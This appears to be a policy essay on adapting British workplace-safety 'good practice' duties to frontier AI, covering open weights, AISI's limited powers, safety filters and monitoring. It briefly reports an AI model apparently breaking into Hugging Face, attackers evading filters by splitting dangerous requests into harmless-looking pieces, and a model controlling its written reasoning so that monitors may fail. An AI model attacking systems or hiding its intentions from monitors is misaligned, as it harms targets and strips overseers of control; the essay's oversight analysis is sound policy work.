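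Open weights have real benefits, and the July AI attack on Hugging Face provided an example. When the company tried to analyse about 17,000 logged events from the break-in, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked its requests to American models. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later argued for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

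This benefit to outsiders would largely not count under HSE's rules, and a developer that keeps its weights private may even gain by charging for access. Researchers, small companies and defenders like Hugging Face would lose. Applied strictly, the test would nearly always favour withholding the weights, because it would leave out most of these losses. A fairer version would subtract from the benefit of withholding any harm that defenders could no longer prevent, just as HSE subtracts the risk that a safety measure moves onto other people.

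The first model to acquire a seriously dangerous ability should usually stay private for some months, because the possible loss is large and the delay sacrifices little. Withholding a model that merely matches what people can already download achieves almost nothing, so the test would seldom require it.

### What counts as good practice when it changes within months?

Most British employers don't need calculations like these, because HSE has had decades to recognise good practice in older industries. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve AI companies with published safety policies. But these policies are the companies' own promises, and by 2026 no regulator had recognised any of them as meeting a legal duty.

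The AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to work on the problem. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because dangers now appear while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements, and it could not, because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

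AISI can therefore only recommend practices, whereas HSE can recognise a practice, inspect a factory to see whether the owner follows it, and prosecute if the owner doesn't. AISI's expertise is still valuable, because otherwise the developers would be the main judges of their own methods. Two weeks before AISI's post, OpenAI proposed a set of training practices that includes tamper-proof records of what agents do and monitors that can automatically pause a training run. OpenAI said it expected the practices "to evolve", according to The Indian Express.

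The test could reasonably start with the safeguards that independent bodies agree on. By mid-October, OpenAI, AISI and the American agencies had all concluded that an agent under test needs tight limits on internet access and close monitoring while it works. OpenAI had good reason to make its rules look adequate, but AISI was correcting its own mistake and had no product to sell. A regulator could have recognised both measures as good practice within weeks, without years of evidence.

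Some practices recognised this quickly will be wrong, so each should have a review date. A regulator could add a measure provisionally once a developer has used it in real work and disclosed its cost, and someone independent has tested its effect. After a serious incident, the regulator might waive the independent test for six months, but the measure should lapse if nobody has shown by then that it works.

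Anthropic's filters show why the rule should specify a result rather than a design. If a regulator had required the 2025 design, developers in 2026 would still have been paying about 23% more for computing to run filters that attackers had learned to evade by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. A rule that required safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack would have let Anthropic switch to the better design at once. The regulator would have to raise the number of hours as attackers improved, particularly now that they can automate the work.

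The cheaper design should also have changed other companies' duties. A developer that rejected filters in 2025 because of their cost might have been justified, but by January 2026 it would have had to reconsider, because the new design had been shown to give better protection at about a twentieth of the cost. Developers could copy such improvements faster if the law protected them from accusations of collusion when they share safety methods.

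Removing a safeguard needs more care than adding one, because companies will always have an interest in dropping expensive safeguards. A developer should not be allowed to drop one just because its rivals have. It should have to show either that a replacement works at least as well, which is HSE's rule for any departure from good practice, or that the safeguard no longer reduces the risk. Monitoring a model's written reasoning may one day stop reducing the risk, since Astra can already control its reasoning better than its predecessor could. If models learn to hide their intentions completely, the monitors will be useless and developers should be free to switch them off, but they would need stronger containment instead. A developer without an adequate substitute would have to stop using the model.

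Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that approving models one at a time can work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. Common Dreams reports their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A list of good practice could have the same effect if regulators treated it as complete. British law requires companies to follow good practice and then look for further measures, and with AI that search would often find something that was not on the list three months earlier.
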